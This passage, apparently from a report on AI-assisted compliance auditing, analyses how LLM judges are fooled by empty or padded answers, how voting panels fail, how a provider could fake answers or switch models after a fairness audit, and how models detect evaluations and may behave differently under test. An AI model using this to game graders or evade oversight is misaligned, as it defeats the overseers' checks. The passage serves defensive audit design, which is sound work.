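The experiment most like a firm rewriting its file until it passes used a language model with only half a billion parameters as the attacker. The model practised maths problems for 500 steps and received a reward whenever the judge passed its answer. Over ten runs of 8,000 answers each, an unrepaired Qwen3-30B wrongly passed an average of 655 answers per run, and a retrained one wrongly passed 42. The share of passes that were deserved rose from 52.5% to 87.9%. Most of the unrepaired judge's false passes went to empty answers, which the attacker had learned to submit without being shown any attacks. Retraining reduced these false passes from 11,594 to 74 across two sets of problems, even though the program's search had not covered empty answers. This is the best evidence that a repair can carry over to new exploits, although such a small model is a weak attacker.

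### From empty answers to compliance files

Tests that replace the whole answer with such an input exaggerate the danger to an auditor, because Halden would add the input to eighty pages of documentation. When Li, Wu and Liu appended the inputs to real wrong answers, the average false-pass rate was 58.1% for Omni-Judge, 27.5% for Llama-3.2-3B and at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges. The rate was zero for both Zhao and colleagues' retrained judge and the version without the extra examples.

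Filters and retraining also fixed different faults. Excluding every input that contained a suspicious marker lowered Omni-Judge's false-pass rate on other families' inputs from 30.4% to 1.4%, a bigger improvement than balanced retraining achieved. The same filter only lowered Qwen3-30B's rate from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary words also caused false passes.

Compliance theatre is harder to address through retraining because it has some content. A developer would need padded versions of non-compliant files, with experts to confirm that the correct verdict is still "not compliant". The developer would also need compliant files containing the same polished phrases. Otherwise the judge could learn to treat polish as a sign of non-compliance and wrongly fail honest firms whose files are well written.

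Retraining the auditor can't help it detect false records, because a file based on doctored logs could be identical to the file of a firm that complies.

### Voting rules and shared errors

If a panel decides by majority, a file passes when more than half of the judges pass it. If it requires unanimity, the file passes only when every judge passes it. With escalation, unanimous verdicts stand and a person decides the cases on which the judges disagree. A later section covers how well people handle these cases.

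Suppose a manipulated file from a non-compliant firm has a 30% chance of fooling each of three judges, independently. It fools a majority if it fools exactly two of them, which can happen in three ways, or all three:

$$3(0.3)^2(0.7) + (0.3)^3 = 0.189 + 0.027 = 0.216$$

Majority voting therefore reduces the risk only from 30% to 21.6%. The probability of fooling all three models is $0.3^3$, or 2.7%, so requiring unanimity looks like an excellent defence.

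Independence is a generous assumption, however, since language models learn from much the same text. Suppose instead that half of the manipulated files affect all three judges alike. Such a file has a 30% chance of fooling all of them and otherwise fools none, while the other half behave as before. The probabilities become

$$P(\text{majority fooled}) = 0.5(0.3) + 0.5(0.216) = 0.258$$

$$P(\text{all three fooled}) = 0.5(0.3) + 0.5(0.027) \approx 0.164$$

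The correlation between any two judges' errors is now 0.5. Majority voting gave little protection before and gives only slightly less now, but unanimous false passes are six times as common as before. Adding judges doesn't solve this. With seven judges, a manipulated file would win a majority 12.6% of the time if errors were independent, and 21.3% of the time with half of the cases shared. No panel of judges who share half of the cases, however large, could get this rate below 15%.

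Requiring all judges to agree before a firm passes also makes honest firms more likely to fail. In the table, each judge is assumed to wrongly fail 10% of honest files from compliant firms, and these errors are assumed to be either independent or shared in half of the cases.

| Outcome with three judges | Independent errors | Half of cases shared |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated file wins a majority | 21.6% | 25.8% |
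| Manipulated file wins all three | 2.7% | 16.4% |
| Manipulated file splits the panel | 63.0% | 31.5% |
| Honest file fails under majority rule | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| Honest file fails under unanimity | 27.1% | 18.6% |
| Honest file splits the panel | 27.0% | 13.5% |

If the judges' errors are independent, requiring a unanimous pass would fail 27.1% of honest, compliant firms, nearly three times as many as a single judge would. If the human reviewer gets the case right, sending split verdicts to that reviewer avoids most of these false fails and still stops every manipulated file that at least one judge catches. But the reviewer has to look at 27% of honest files.

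Requiring a unanimous pass also helps anyone who wants Halden to fail. If a planted passage has a 30% chance of turning each of three independent judges against a compliant firm, at least one judge would fail the firm 65.7% of the time. Escalating split decisions to a human is again the better rule, because turning one or two judges would only trigger a review. The saboteur would have to turn all three to fail the firm outright.

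### Measured results for panels under attack

Maloyan tested majority-vote panels of models from different developers. His adaptive attack succeeded 19.3% of the time against a seven-model panel, compared with 73.8% against Gemma-3-4B alone. Panels of five to seven models reduced the success rate by 47 to 55 percentage points. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025), an earlier paper on the same attack, reports reductions of 20 to 47 points for panels of diverse models.

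The larger reductions look impressive partly because they are measured against the weakest judge. Claude 3 Opus alone let through 42.9% of attacks. A regulator already using it would have cut that rate by about 24 percentage points with the seven-model panel, which is still a larger reduction than most of the filters produced.

Voting alone probably can't explain the result. By the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority vote improves on its members only if each is right more than half the time. The majority of three independent judges as weak as Gemma-3-4B would be wrong 83% of the time. Maloyan attacked five judges separately, and the attacks succeeded between 42.9% and 73.8% of the time. Even a panel of all five would be wrong about 66% of the time if their errors were independent. Maloyan attributes the gain for Gemma to the variety of the models. Variety probably helps because text tuned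 to one judge works less well on the others. If so, an attacker who could query the entire panel and tune the text to all its members would probably succeed more than 19.3% of the time. Halden could do that if it ran the panel on its own computers.

Averaging the judges' probabilities is an alternative to counting votes. Maloyan proves a limit on how far manipulation can move such an average. If $p_j(\cdot\mid x)$ is judge $j$'s probability for each possible output on file $x$, $\bar p$ is the average over $m$ judges, and $D$ is a suitable measure of the distance between two distributions, then

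$$D\big(\bar p(\cdot\mid x),\ \bar p(\cdot\mid x')\big) \le \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} D\big(p_j(\cdot\mid x),\ p_j(\cdot\mid x')\big)$$

for an original file $x$ and a manipulated version $x'$. The panel's average moves no further than its members move on average, but it can move further than the most robust member alone. So a regulator with one good judge could make its auditor easier to manipulate by averaging in two weak ones. The proof doesn't cover votes on finished verdicts, which is how Maloyan's panels worked.

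Asking one model several times is not a substitute for a panel of different models. Zhao and colleagues had a judge reason step by step five times and took the majority verdict. Compared with a single direct answer, this lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average false-pass rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. The prompt and the number of votes changed together, so the reasoning may have caused the increase, but the five votes clearly didn't correct it, as one would expect when the same model repeats the same mistake.

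### How often different models make the same mistake

Ideally, a regulator would know how often a manipulated file fools two judges at once, and compare that with the product of their separate rates. The separate rates can't show the correlation, but they limit what a panel can achieve. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on one set of maths problems, a single input containing no evidence fooled Qwen2.5-72B 88.6% of the time and LLaMA3-70B 88.5% of the time. It must therefore have fooled both on at least 77.1% of the problems. A three-judge panel that included both models and decided by majority would wrongly pass at least 77% of cases, whatever the third judge did. The two models come from different companies, Alibaba and Meta, which was not enough to protect them.

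Other pairs seem to have complementary weaknesses. The average false-pass rate of o1 was 17.6% on school arithmetic and 0.4% on competition problems, whereas for Claude 4 Sonnet it was 4.7% and 28.2%. If a pass required both judges to agree, the false-pass rate could be at most 4.7% on the arithmetic and 0.4% on the competition problems, because inputs can't fool both judges more often than they fool the stronger one. This limit holds however correlated the judges' errors are, which is a good argument for giving a veto to at least one judge that has done well under attack. Model size is a poor guide to choosing that judge, since Qwen2.5-72B was far easier to fool than Qwen2.5-7B.

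The AdvJudge-Zero results are also mixed. Before retraining, inputs found on other model families worked almost as well on Qwen3-30B as inputs from its own family, but on Omni-Judge they worked less than a third as often. The judge General-Verifier resisted nearly all the inputs, with false-pass rates below 4% on every set of questions, but it had wrongly passed up to 87% of cases in Zhao and colleagues' tests, which used different inputs and prompts. Panel members therefore have to be chosen by testing them against many kinds of manipulation, ideally on compliance files, rather than by brand or by their score on one kind of attack. Using technically different models also doesn't make a panel independent of whoever pays for it, which a later section covers.

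### Disagreement as a warning sign

Maloyan's design sends a file for manual review when the share of judges who agree with the verdict falls below a threshold, because low agreement may indicate manipulation. Sarkar's test of financial promotions offers some support for this, since the two judges agreed much less on the stuffed Consumer Duty promotions than on the honest ones.

A small experiment with newer models is less encouraging. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) had an attacking model try to talk Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 into harmful answers, over 15 conversations of up to ten rounds. The same three models then served as judges, rating each answer from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (full compliance) without seeing one another's scores. The attacker succeeded in four conversations, and in all four every judge gave a score of 4 or 5. The judges disagreed mostly over whether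 a refusal was flat (1) or polite (2).

In this experiment, the judges disagreed mostly where the scoring criteria were unclear, and never on the serious cases. The attacker was trying to manipulate the models that gave the answers, not the judges, so the judges may have agreed on the four successful attacks simply because those were obvious. The experiment doesn't show how a panel of judges behaves when someone is trying to fool it. Owiredu-Ashley argues that taking the median score prevented errors that individual judges would have made, but the experiment had no human labels to show whether the median or the outlier was right.

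For an auditor, the unclear line might be whether a vague description of human oversight counts as a procedure. Disagreement there is useful because it shows the regulator which requirement needs clearer criteria or a human decision. It is much weaker as evidence against a particular firm, as is a detector's flag. Suppose the panel reviews 980 honest files from compliant firms and 20 manipulated ones from non-compliant firms, with the error rates in the table above. With independent errors, it would split on about 277 files, of which only 13 would be manipulated. With half of the cases shared, it would split on about 139, including 6 manipulated ones. Either way, fewer than one split in twenty would involve manipulation. In the shared case, about three manipulated files would also pass unanimously, so the regulator's random re-examination of passes has to include unanimous ones.

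*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes that audits of AI agents that handle money use at least three judges of different design. The judges' agreement, measured by kappa, would have to stay above 0.4, so that they are judging roughly the same thing, and below 0.95, so that they don't all apply the same standard. Judges would be checked periodically and replaced if they agreed too closely with the panel's median. Baxi states this range as an assumption and cites earlier panels with a kappa of about 0.69 to 0.75. Those panels show that agreement can fall within the range, but not that it makes a panel harder to manipulate, which Baxi doesn't report testing.

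The upper limit could even remove good judges. Suppose two judges are each right on 99% of files, their errors are independent, and half the files comply. They agree on 98% of files, which gives a kappa of 0.96, so the rule would call for a replacement because both judges are accurate. Two judges with a kappa of 0.7 on honest files could still both pass every file that contains the same stuffed phrase. A regulator would have to test for this by giving the whole panel the same manipulated files, whose correct verdicts are known, and counting how often all the judges pass the same file.

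## What theory says an audit can guarantee when the provider cheats

Retraining and panels improve how an auditor reads Halden's documents. The auditor also sends made-up applicants to Halden's scoring model, and careful reading doesn't help if the model that answers isn't the one the banks use. Halden could replace the model after the audit, or give the auditor false answers during it. Computer scientists have worked out what an auditor can still conclude in these cases. Their evidence is theorems and experiments on small statistical classifiers, some trained on credit data. None of this work tests a language model as the auditor.

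### What the answers leave open

Most of this work audits a single property, demographic parity, which compares approval rates in two groups. For a model $h$, the gap is

$$\mu(h) = P(h(X)=1 \mid A=1) - P(h(X)=1 \mid A=0)$$

where $h(X)=1$ means that the model approves applicant $X$, $A=1$ means that the applicant is 25 or over, and $A=0$ means under 25. If Halden approves 70% of older applicants and 40% of younger ones, the gap is 0.3, or 30 points. The formula ignores who would repay, so a gap doesn't prove unfairness by itself. Halden's actual defect, rejecting creditworthy young people, would show up better in a comparison of creditworthy applicants only, and several of the results extend to that version.

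Once the auditor has queried a set of applicants $S$, some models are ruled out and others remain possible:

$$\mathcal{H}(h,S) = \{h' \in \mathcal{H} : h'(x) = h(x) \text{ for all } x \in S\}$$

$\mathcal{H}$ is the family of models that Halden might use. The auditor's remaining uncertainty is the spread of the gap over the models that are left:

$$\mathrm{diam}_\mu = \max_{h' \in \mathcal{H}(h,S)} \mu(h') - \min_{h' \in \mathcal{H}(h,S)} \mu(h')$$

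In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate is within a chosen error $\epsilon$ of the true fairness gap for every model consistent with the provider's answers. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint of the range of possible gaps, so that range must be at most $2\epsilon$ wide.

Suppose there are only ten possible applicants, five in each age group. The auditor queries two from each group, and Halden approves one of the two in each group.

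| Group | Approved | Rejected | Not queried | Possible approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or over | 1 | 1 | 3 | 20% to 80% |
| Under 25 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 20% to 80% |

The gap among the four queried applicants is zero. But if Halden can use any model, the other six answers could each be yes or no, which leaves $2^6 = 64$ possible models. Their gaps run from −60 to +60 points, a spread of 120 points, or 1.2. Halden could pass the audit and then approve 80% of older applicants and 20% of younger ones without contradicting any answer it gave.

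The guarantee also assumes that Halden keeps giving everyone those same four answers. The auditor can ask again later, but if Halden recognises the auditor's account, it can repeat the old answers there and give the banks different ones. Only an unannounced re-check, covered in a later section, tests the assumption properly.

### Clever queries work against simple models

The auditor can do much better if it knows what kind of model Halden uses. Suppose the model approves everyone whose income is above some cut-off. For ten applicants with different incomes, there are only eleven such models, one for each possible number of approvals. The auditor can ask about someone near the middle, rule out about half of the models, and repeat with the rest. Four queries are always enough to find which applicants the model approves, and the spread is then zero.

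Yan and Zhang generalise this strategy. Let $V$ be the set of models still possible, and let $V_x^{+}$ and $V_x^{-}$ be the models in it that approve and reject applicant $x$. The cost $C(V)$ is the number of queries still needed in the worst case. It is zero once the spread is small enough, and until then

$$C(V) = 1 + \min_x \max\{C(V_x^{+}),\ C(V_x^{-})\}$$

At each step, the auditor picks the applicant for whom the less helpful answer does the least harm to the audit. Yan and Zhang prove that no deterministic strategy needs fewer queries in the worst case. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient program can compute that worst-case number of queries even roughly, so they also provide a practical algorithm that may need more queries. For some linear models, which add up weighted facts and apply a cut-off, known methods need a number of queries roughly proportional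 to the number of facts, provided that applicants are conveniently distributed. Halden's model uses forty facts, so an audit of this kind could need fairly few queries if the model were linear.

This advantage disappears when the model can fit anything. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that the spread is then exactly

$$\mathrm{diam}_\mu = 2 - \big(P(X \in S \mid A=1) + P(X \in S \mid A=0)\big)$$

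In the ten-applicant example this is $2 - (2/5 + 2/5) = 1.2$, as before. The result depends only on the share of each group that the auditor queried, not on which people were chosen or what the model answered. Halden's answer about one applicant reveals nothing about its answer about another, so picking people at random works as well as planning every query, as long as both methods query the same number from each group.

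If the auditor queries a share $q$ of each group, the spread is $2(1-q)$ and the midpoint estimate can be wrong by up to $1-q$. To guarantee an estimate within five points despite manipulation, the auditor therefore has to query 95% of all possible applicants, or 190,000 queries if each group has 100,000. If Halden could be trusted not to change anything, about 770 random queries per group would give the same precision with 95% confidence.

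Real models fall between these extremes. Godinot and colleagues tested linear models, simple neural networks, decision trees and boosted trees (which combine many small decision trees) on three tabular datasets, using 10% of each as the audit set. The spread was larger for types of model that could fit random labels more easily, and it came close to its maximum of 2 on two of the datasets. On the two larger datasets, the settings that gave the best predictions left a spread near zero, so an honest firm would usually be easy to audit. But a firm could choose settings that made its model much harder to audit, and in most cases this lowered its best achievable accuracy by less than one percentage point.

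That small loss of accuracy makes cheating look easier than it probably is. The figure is for the most accurate model a firm could train with the flexible settings, not the model it deploys after the audit. To reach the largest possible gap, Halden would have to approve nearly everyone in one group and reject nearly everyone in the other, which no lender would want. The spread limits what the auditor can rule out, but it doesn't predict what Halden would do.

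Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how far a company can widen its gap in one direction, again assuming that its model can fit anything. The increase available to it is at least

$$\frac{N - B}{s_{\max}}$$

where $B$ is the number of queries, $s_{\max}$ is the size of the larger group, and $N$ counts the people whose answers the company would want to change. Suppose Halden's model approves 60% of 1,000 older and 60% of 1,000 younger applicants. To widen the gap, Halden would approve the 400 older people it rejected and reject the 600 younger people it approved, so $N$ is 1,000. If the auditor queries 300 people, Halden can still open a gap of 70 points. Even this figure assumes that the auditor spends every query on one of those 1,000 people, which it can't do without knowing the answers in advance. With random queries, about half would be wasted and the gap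 could reach about 85 points.

In Verma and colleagues' experiments, companies limited to ordinary model types had less room to cheat than the formula allows. Querying the model about people close to the boundary between approval and rejection reduced that room more than random queries did, especially for neural networks. However, the researchers selected those people using the model's own predictions and confidence, which an outside auditor would rarely have for everyone.

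### Knowledge that the provider doesn't have

If Halden can recognise the audit, it can falsify its answers to the auditor without changing the model the banks use. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) studies this case when the provider receives all the queries at once. The paper proposes checking the answers against something the auditor already knows. Halden's auditor, for example, might have a file of past borrowers that records whether each one repaid. It would submit them as applicants and check whether the approval rates are equal and whether the decisions are about as accurate as a decent credit model's should be. If Halden has approved many bad risks to close the gap, its accuracy will look suspiciously low.

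The auditor has to keep the file private. The proof is short. If the provider knows which answers the auditor would believe, and some of them are fair, it can send those. An auditor that tests credit models on a well-known public dataset has this problem.

With a private file, the chance of catching a provider that falsifies as few answers as possible depends on the number of queries and on two distances. One is how far the true outcomes in the file are from parity. The other is how much error the auditor tolerates before it becomes suspicious. If the two distances are equal, detection is certain. If the outcomes in the file already satisfy parity, the chance of detection is zero, because moving towards parity can only bring Halden's answers closer to the truth. (The calculation assumes that the auditor never suspects an honest provider and considers all believable models equally likely.)

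That second case is a serious problem for Halden's auditor. If young borrowers in the file repaid as often as older ones, then a fabricated approval of a creditworthy 23-year-old is also a correct decision, and Halden's fabricated answers would look more accurate than its real ones. The method catches firms that have to give less accurate answers to look fair, but some of the least defensible discrimination can be hidden without losing accuracy.

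Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the method on predictions of employment from US census data and on photographs of celebrities. To falsify the answers, they used existing techniques for making unfair models fairer, but applied them only to the audit set. Without a detection threshold, these techniques could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. The researchers then set a threshold based on the best accuracy they could achieve and used up to 5,000 queries. The hidden gap shrank to zero in only one of the four settings shown, which was detecting whether someone in a photograph is smiling. Good models all do well on that task, so the auditor can treat a small loss of accuracy as suspicious. Loan defaults are much harder to predict, which would let Halden hide a larger gap.

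### Hiding the queries

Another approach is to stop the provider from learning which answers matter. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report on Meta as an example. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public ad library for scams. Meta reportedly tracked their search terms, ran the same searches, and deleted the ads that came up.

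In the researchers' protocol, R²esPIR, the auditor and Halden first agree on a large list of applicants, the candidate set. Halden runs its model on all of them and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a digest, a short cryptographic fingerprint that commits Halden to the table without revealing the answers. The auditor secretly picks a random part of the list as its audit set, fetches the answers for those applicants, and calculates the gap. Halden passes if the gap is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$.

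The auditor fetches answers using private information retrieval, which lets someone read a database entry without the database's owner learning which one. As a simplified example, suppose the table contains the answers (1, 0, 1) and the auditor wants the second one. It prepares the list (0, 1, 0), with a 1 in the position it wants. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives $1\times0 + 0\times1 + 1\times0 = 0$, the second answer. The auditor encrypts its list before sending it, so Halden does the arithmetic without being able to read the list, and only the auditor can decrypt the result. The encryption hides each number in linear equations with small random errors, which are believed to be very hard to solve without the key. The scheme, VeriSimplePIR, also lets the auditor check that the replies come from the table Halden committed to, so Halden can't alter its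 answers partway through.

To catch false answers in the table, the auditor includes some canaries, applicants for whom it already knows Halden's real answer. If Halden falsifies $m$ of $N$ answers and the auditor has $k$ canaries, each with a probability $q$ of going unrecognised, then

$$P(\text{detected}) = 1 - \left(1 - q\,\frac{m}{N}\right)^k$$

In an ordinary audit, where Halden sees the queries, it has to falsify at least $(|d| - \varepsilon)\,n_{\min}$ answers, where $d$ is the true gap and $n_{\min}$ the size of the smaller group in the audit set. This can be a tiny number. With 200 people in each group, hiding one point takes two false answers. When the queries are hidden, the number that is enough to pass with probability $1-\delta$ is

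$$\left(|d| - \varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}\right) N_{\min}$$

where $N_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller group in the whole candidate set. Halden now has to fix a longer list, and it needs a safety margin (the square root) because it can't tell which random sample the auditor will draw.

In the experiments, these quantities were calculated for three datasets and a provider trying to hide half of its gap. The candidate set was twice the size of the audit set, each canary had an 80% chance of going unrecognised, and the provider facing hidden queries wanted an 80% chance of passing. The table shows detection rates with 50 canaries.

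| Data and groups | False answers, ordinary audit | False answers, hidden queries | Detected, ordinary audit | Detected, hidden queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default, by age | 34 | 134 | 18.3% | 32.9% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), by race | 39 | 156 | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| Hateful posts, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The first row is close to Halden's situation. The true gap there was only 2.7 points, so the provider had little to hide, and the auditor would need about 290 canaries to have a 90% chance of catching it, even with hidden queries.

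Most of the improvement in detection depends on how cautious the cheating provider is. The formula gives a number of false answers that is enough to pass, but fewer might also be enough. Its safety margin is so wide for these datasets that the published counts match a provider that removes its entire gap when the queries are hidden, and only half of it when they aren't. For the COMPAS data, a normal approximation suggests that a provider willing to take more risk could have an 80% chance of passing with about 94 false answers instead of 156. Fifty canaries would then catch it about 75% of the time, compared with 68% in an ordinary audit. Hiding the queries helps more when each falsification is expensive, as it would be for a company that has to delete paid advertisements.

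Canaries are also harder to obtain than you would expect from the formula. Godinot and colleagues propose getting the labels from crowd workers or the provider's public service. But the credit model was right only 82% of the time, so an honest provider's decisions would differ from the true outcomes on about 9 of 50 canaries. The auditor instead needs Halden's genuine decisions as labels, which the banks that buy its scores could supply.

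The cryptography takes little time or bandwidth. For a 128 KiB table, which holds about a million yes-or-no answers at one bit each, the online part of a retrieval took about a millisecond and used 8 KiB of bandwidth. For an 8 GiB table, it took 3.6 seconds and used 2.4 MiB. Those timings exclude preparing the digest and running the model on the candidate set, though a credit scorer can process thousands of applicants very quickly.

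### A new model after the audit

R²esPIR was designed to protect against a provider that falsifies its answers but leaves its deployed model unchanged. It doesn't protect against one that passes the audit honestly and then switches models, because the digest commits Halden to a table of past answers, not to the model it runs later.

Hiding the queries could still make a switch riskier if the auditor repeated them later. Suppose the auditor had hidden its four queries among the ten applicants, and Halden then changed its answers for three people. The probability that none of the three was in the audit set is 35/210, or one in six, so an auditor that repeated its queries without being recognised would notice the change five times out of six. If Halden knows which four people the auditor asked about, it can change only other people's answers, and repeating the queries will never reveal the switch.

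But Halden knows the whole candidate set. It could store the old answers for everyone on that list and use a new model for everyone else. Even re-checking the entire list would then find nothing. This is the model that can fit anything, so the formula for its spread applies again, with the candidate set as the queried group. An auditor would have to draw new applicants from outside the list or obtain proof that the audited model is the deployed one (see the next section).

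### Systems that recognise a test

In the cases so far, someone at the company has decided to cheat. But if Halden replaced its human reviewers with a language model, the model might behave differently under test without anyone at the company intending it.

Many current models internally distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes simple classifiers, called probes, that use six models' internal states to try to tell test prompts from deployment prompts. For every model, the best probe had an AUROC above 0.7, meaning that it scored a random test prompt higher than a random deployment prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because its outputs mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

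These measurements depend on how researchers set them up. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that which model wrote the deployment transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variance in measured awareness and could change which models ranked highest. A prompt that drew out awareness well in one model could do little better than chance in another.

A model can also recognise a test without acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% between the two settings. Other results, reviewed in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), are mixed. In some experiments, changing a model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour, though not always in the same direction. In another, adding or removing explicit remarks about being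 tested had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models.

An auditor can't assume that the effect is small for the system it is auditing. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) analyses models whose behaviour depends on a feature that is rare in tests and common in use. If the feature appears in one test query in a thousand, an audit of 300 queries has a 74% chance of missing it. Hiding the audit set doesn't help, because the model answers every query in the candidate set, and all of them may look like tests. Copying queries from real traffic is a better precaution, since it removes many of the cues that a query is a test.

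### From yes-or-no classifiers to language models

The theorems concern models that give each input a fixed yes or no. An auditor can force a language model into this form by fixing a list of prompts, turning off random variation as far as possible, and scoring each answer as pass or fail. The pessimistic results then apply to that list. If the provider can attach any answer to any prompt, it can still answer the untested prompts however it likes, and choosing prompts carefully does no better than drawing the same numbers from each group at random. Random sampling still gives an unbiased estimate of the average over the prompts it was drawn from. But the list covers a tiny part of what users might write, and the audit guarantees nothing about a prompt worded even slightly differently from those on the list.

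The warning about public knowledge carries over because it doesn't depend on the type of model. A provider that knows which answers the auditor will believe can supply them. The calculated chance of detection with a private file doesn't carry over in the same way, since most prompts have no single correct answer. The savings from clever queries don't either, because they require a small, known family of models. Private information retrieval can fetch stored text as well as single bits, but this needs more resources. The text then has to be judged, and if a model does the judging, the audit is subject to all of that model's weaknesses.

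Exact consistency is the hardest assumption to keep, because a language model may answer the same prompt differently even if nobody has changed it. A different answer therefore doesn't prove that the provider has switched models. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses a statistical test, which can raise false alarms and miss real changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) compares the average probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens, and can detect a change as small as a single step of further training. The method requests only one token of output each time, and its reported cost is a thousand times lower than that of existing methods. For open-weight models, which the auditor can run for comparison, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that can also detect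 a provider that substitutes a cheaper version for only some of its answers.

A regulator could use such a test to decide when to repeat an audit. The regulator would still have to find out whether the change affected compliance, because providers update their models for many ordinary reasons. The test also has to run on the service that customers use. If Halden keeps the audited model running only for the regulator's account, the test will correctly detect no change.

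## Prototypes that check evidence at its source

An AI auditor sees only what Halden sends, so a doctored review log or a model that runs only for the regulator's account can fool it. The alternative is to record events as they happen, in a form that Halden can't easily change later, and to get proof of which program is answering. Engineers have built prototypes from file hashes, signed logs, secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs. Most of the evidence comes from demonstrations that these prototypes run, not from tests against someone trying to cheat.

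### Hashes and append-only logs

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but changing one digit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint. An auditor that keeps the hash of Halden's accuracy table can later tell whether the table has changed.

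For a growing log, Halden's software can chain the records together:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the $i$-th record (such as a refusal that a reviewer approved after 4 seconds), $H$ is the hash function, and $\|$ joins two pieces of text. Each fingerprint depends on every earlier record, so if Halden changes record 500 from 4 seconds to 240, $h_{500}$ and all later fingerprints change too. A digital signature on each entry shows whose key was used to approve it.

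Halden could still rewrite the whole log, recompute the chain and sign everything again with its own key, so someone else has to hold a recent fingerprint. If the software sends the latest one to a bank every evening, Halden can alter the day's records before then, but after any change to earlier days the log will no longer match the bank's copy. Large logs arrange the hashes in a tree, which lets an auditor confirm that a record belongs to a log of a million entries by checking about 20 hashes, because $2^{20}$ is just over a million.

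This protects the recorded facts behind the submitted text from later changes, as long as the bank doesn't collude with Halden and the software writes accurate entries. A witnessed log can also protect the auditor. If only logged runs count, and each entry contains the hashes of the file, prompt and model, Halden can't secretly discard nineteen unfavourable reports.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) reports measurements from a company that monitors 3,413 public web addresses. Of 298 pages whose hash changed between visits, 294 kept the same length, so a simpler check of file size would have missed nearly every change. The company also excluded 82 addresses because it might have read only part of the page. For 74 of them, its software had stopped at its limit of about 8.4 million bytes. The hash of a truncated page is valid, but it covers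 only the part that the software read.

Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to state whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what the record leaves out and why. Halden could keep an otherwise flawless log that omits every refusal for one bank. To catch this, the auditor would have to compare the number of entries with the number of refusals the bank received.

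### Hash checks on two working systems

In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) turned the AI Act's technical duties into 43 pass-or-fail checks that run when a firm updates its AI system and while the system is in use. They tried the checks on a high-risk advice chatbot and a marketing text generator. The chatbot looks up passages in 84,000 documents before it answers, so replacing the documents can change its answers even if the model stays the same.

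One check compares the hash of the document collection with the hash from the last assessment. It caught the first of three rebuilds over six weeks. None of the rebuilds had prompted a reassessment or an update to the chatbot's fact sheet. The hash showed that the documents had changed, but not that the change did harm. A fixed set of 500 questions showed the harm, as the rate of made-up content in the answers rose from 3.2% to 7.1% over the same period.

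The software reproduced all eight issues that a team of lawyers and engineers had found by hand in the chatbot, and all four issues in the text generator. The chatbot audit took 18 hours of work instead of 72, and people spent 14 of the 18 reviewing failed checks. Besides the rebuilds, the issues included missing source records for a third of the fine-tuning data. Another was an unlogged setting for random variation, which meant two users could get contradictory advice with no record of why.

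Nobody in either case was trying to deceive the software. A dishonest firm that controls its own pipeline could replace the stored hash along with the documents, or switch the check off. Keeping the reference hash with a regulator would stop the firm from replacing it, and logging every check would at least reveal when the check had been switched off. Paul and Nandy tested neither defence. Their sample of two systems is also small, and they don't give a false-alarm rate.

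The checks also contain choices that a firm could exploit. The Act asks for "appropriate" robustness without giving a number, so Paul and Nandy compute the pass mark as

$$\tau_{\text{deploy}} = \max(\tau_{\text{floor}},\ \tau_{\text{baseline}} - \delta)$$

where $\tau_{\text{floor}}$ is a minimum taken from a published benchmark or standard, $\tau_{\text{baseline}}$ is the level that the provider claimed in its own documentation, and $\delta$ is the fall that it declares tolerable. Suppose the floor is 80% and $\delta$ is 3 points. A provider that claims 95% has to reach 92%, while one that claims 82% only has to reach 80%. A modest claim earns an easier test. Paul and Nandy record all three numbers with their sources so that an assessor can contest them, which helps, but a regulator facing dishonest firms should probably set the baseline itself.

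The check on human oversight involves a similar choice. Staff reviewed 50 of the chatbot's 12,000 daily answers, and the software rated this as far too few to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence. If that means seeing at least one bad answer when 5% are bad, a random sample of 59 is enough, and 50 is close. If it means estimating the error rate to within five percentage points, the sample could need to be about 370, and the software's rating makes more sense on this stricter reading. Software can apply either definition consistently, but a person still has to choose which one to use.

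### Audits inside secure hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated area of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so even the computer's operator shouldn't be able to read or change what runs there. The hardware also holds a secret key that nobody can extract, and uses it to sign attestations of what software is running inside.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use an enclave when a provider won't reveal its model to the auditor and the auditor won't reveal its test questions to the provider. The procedure has four steps:

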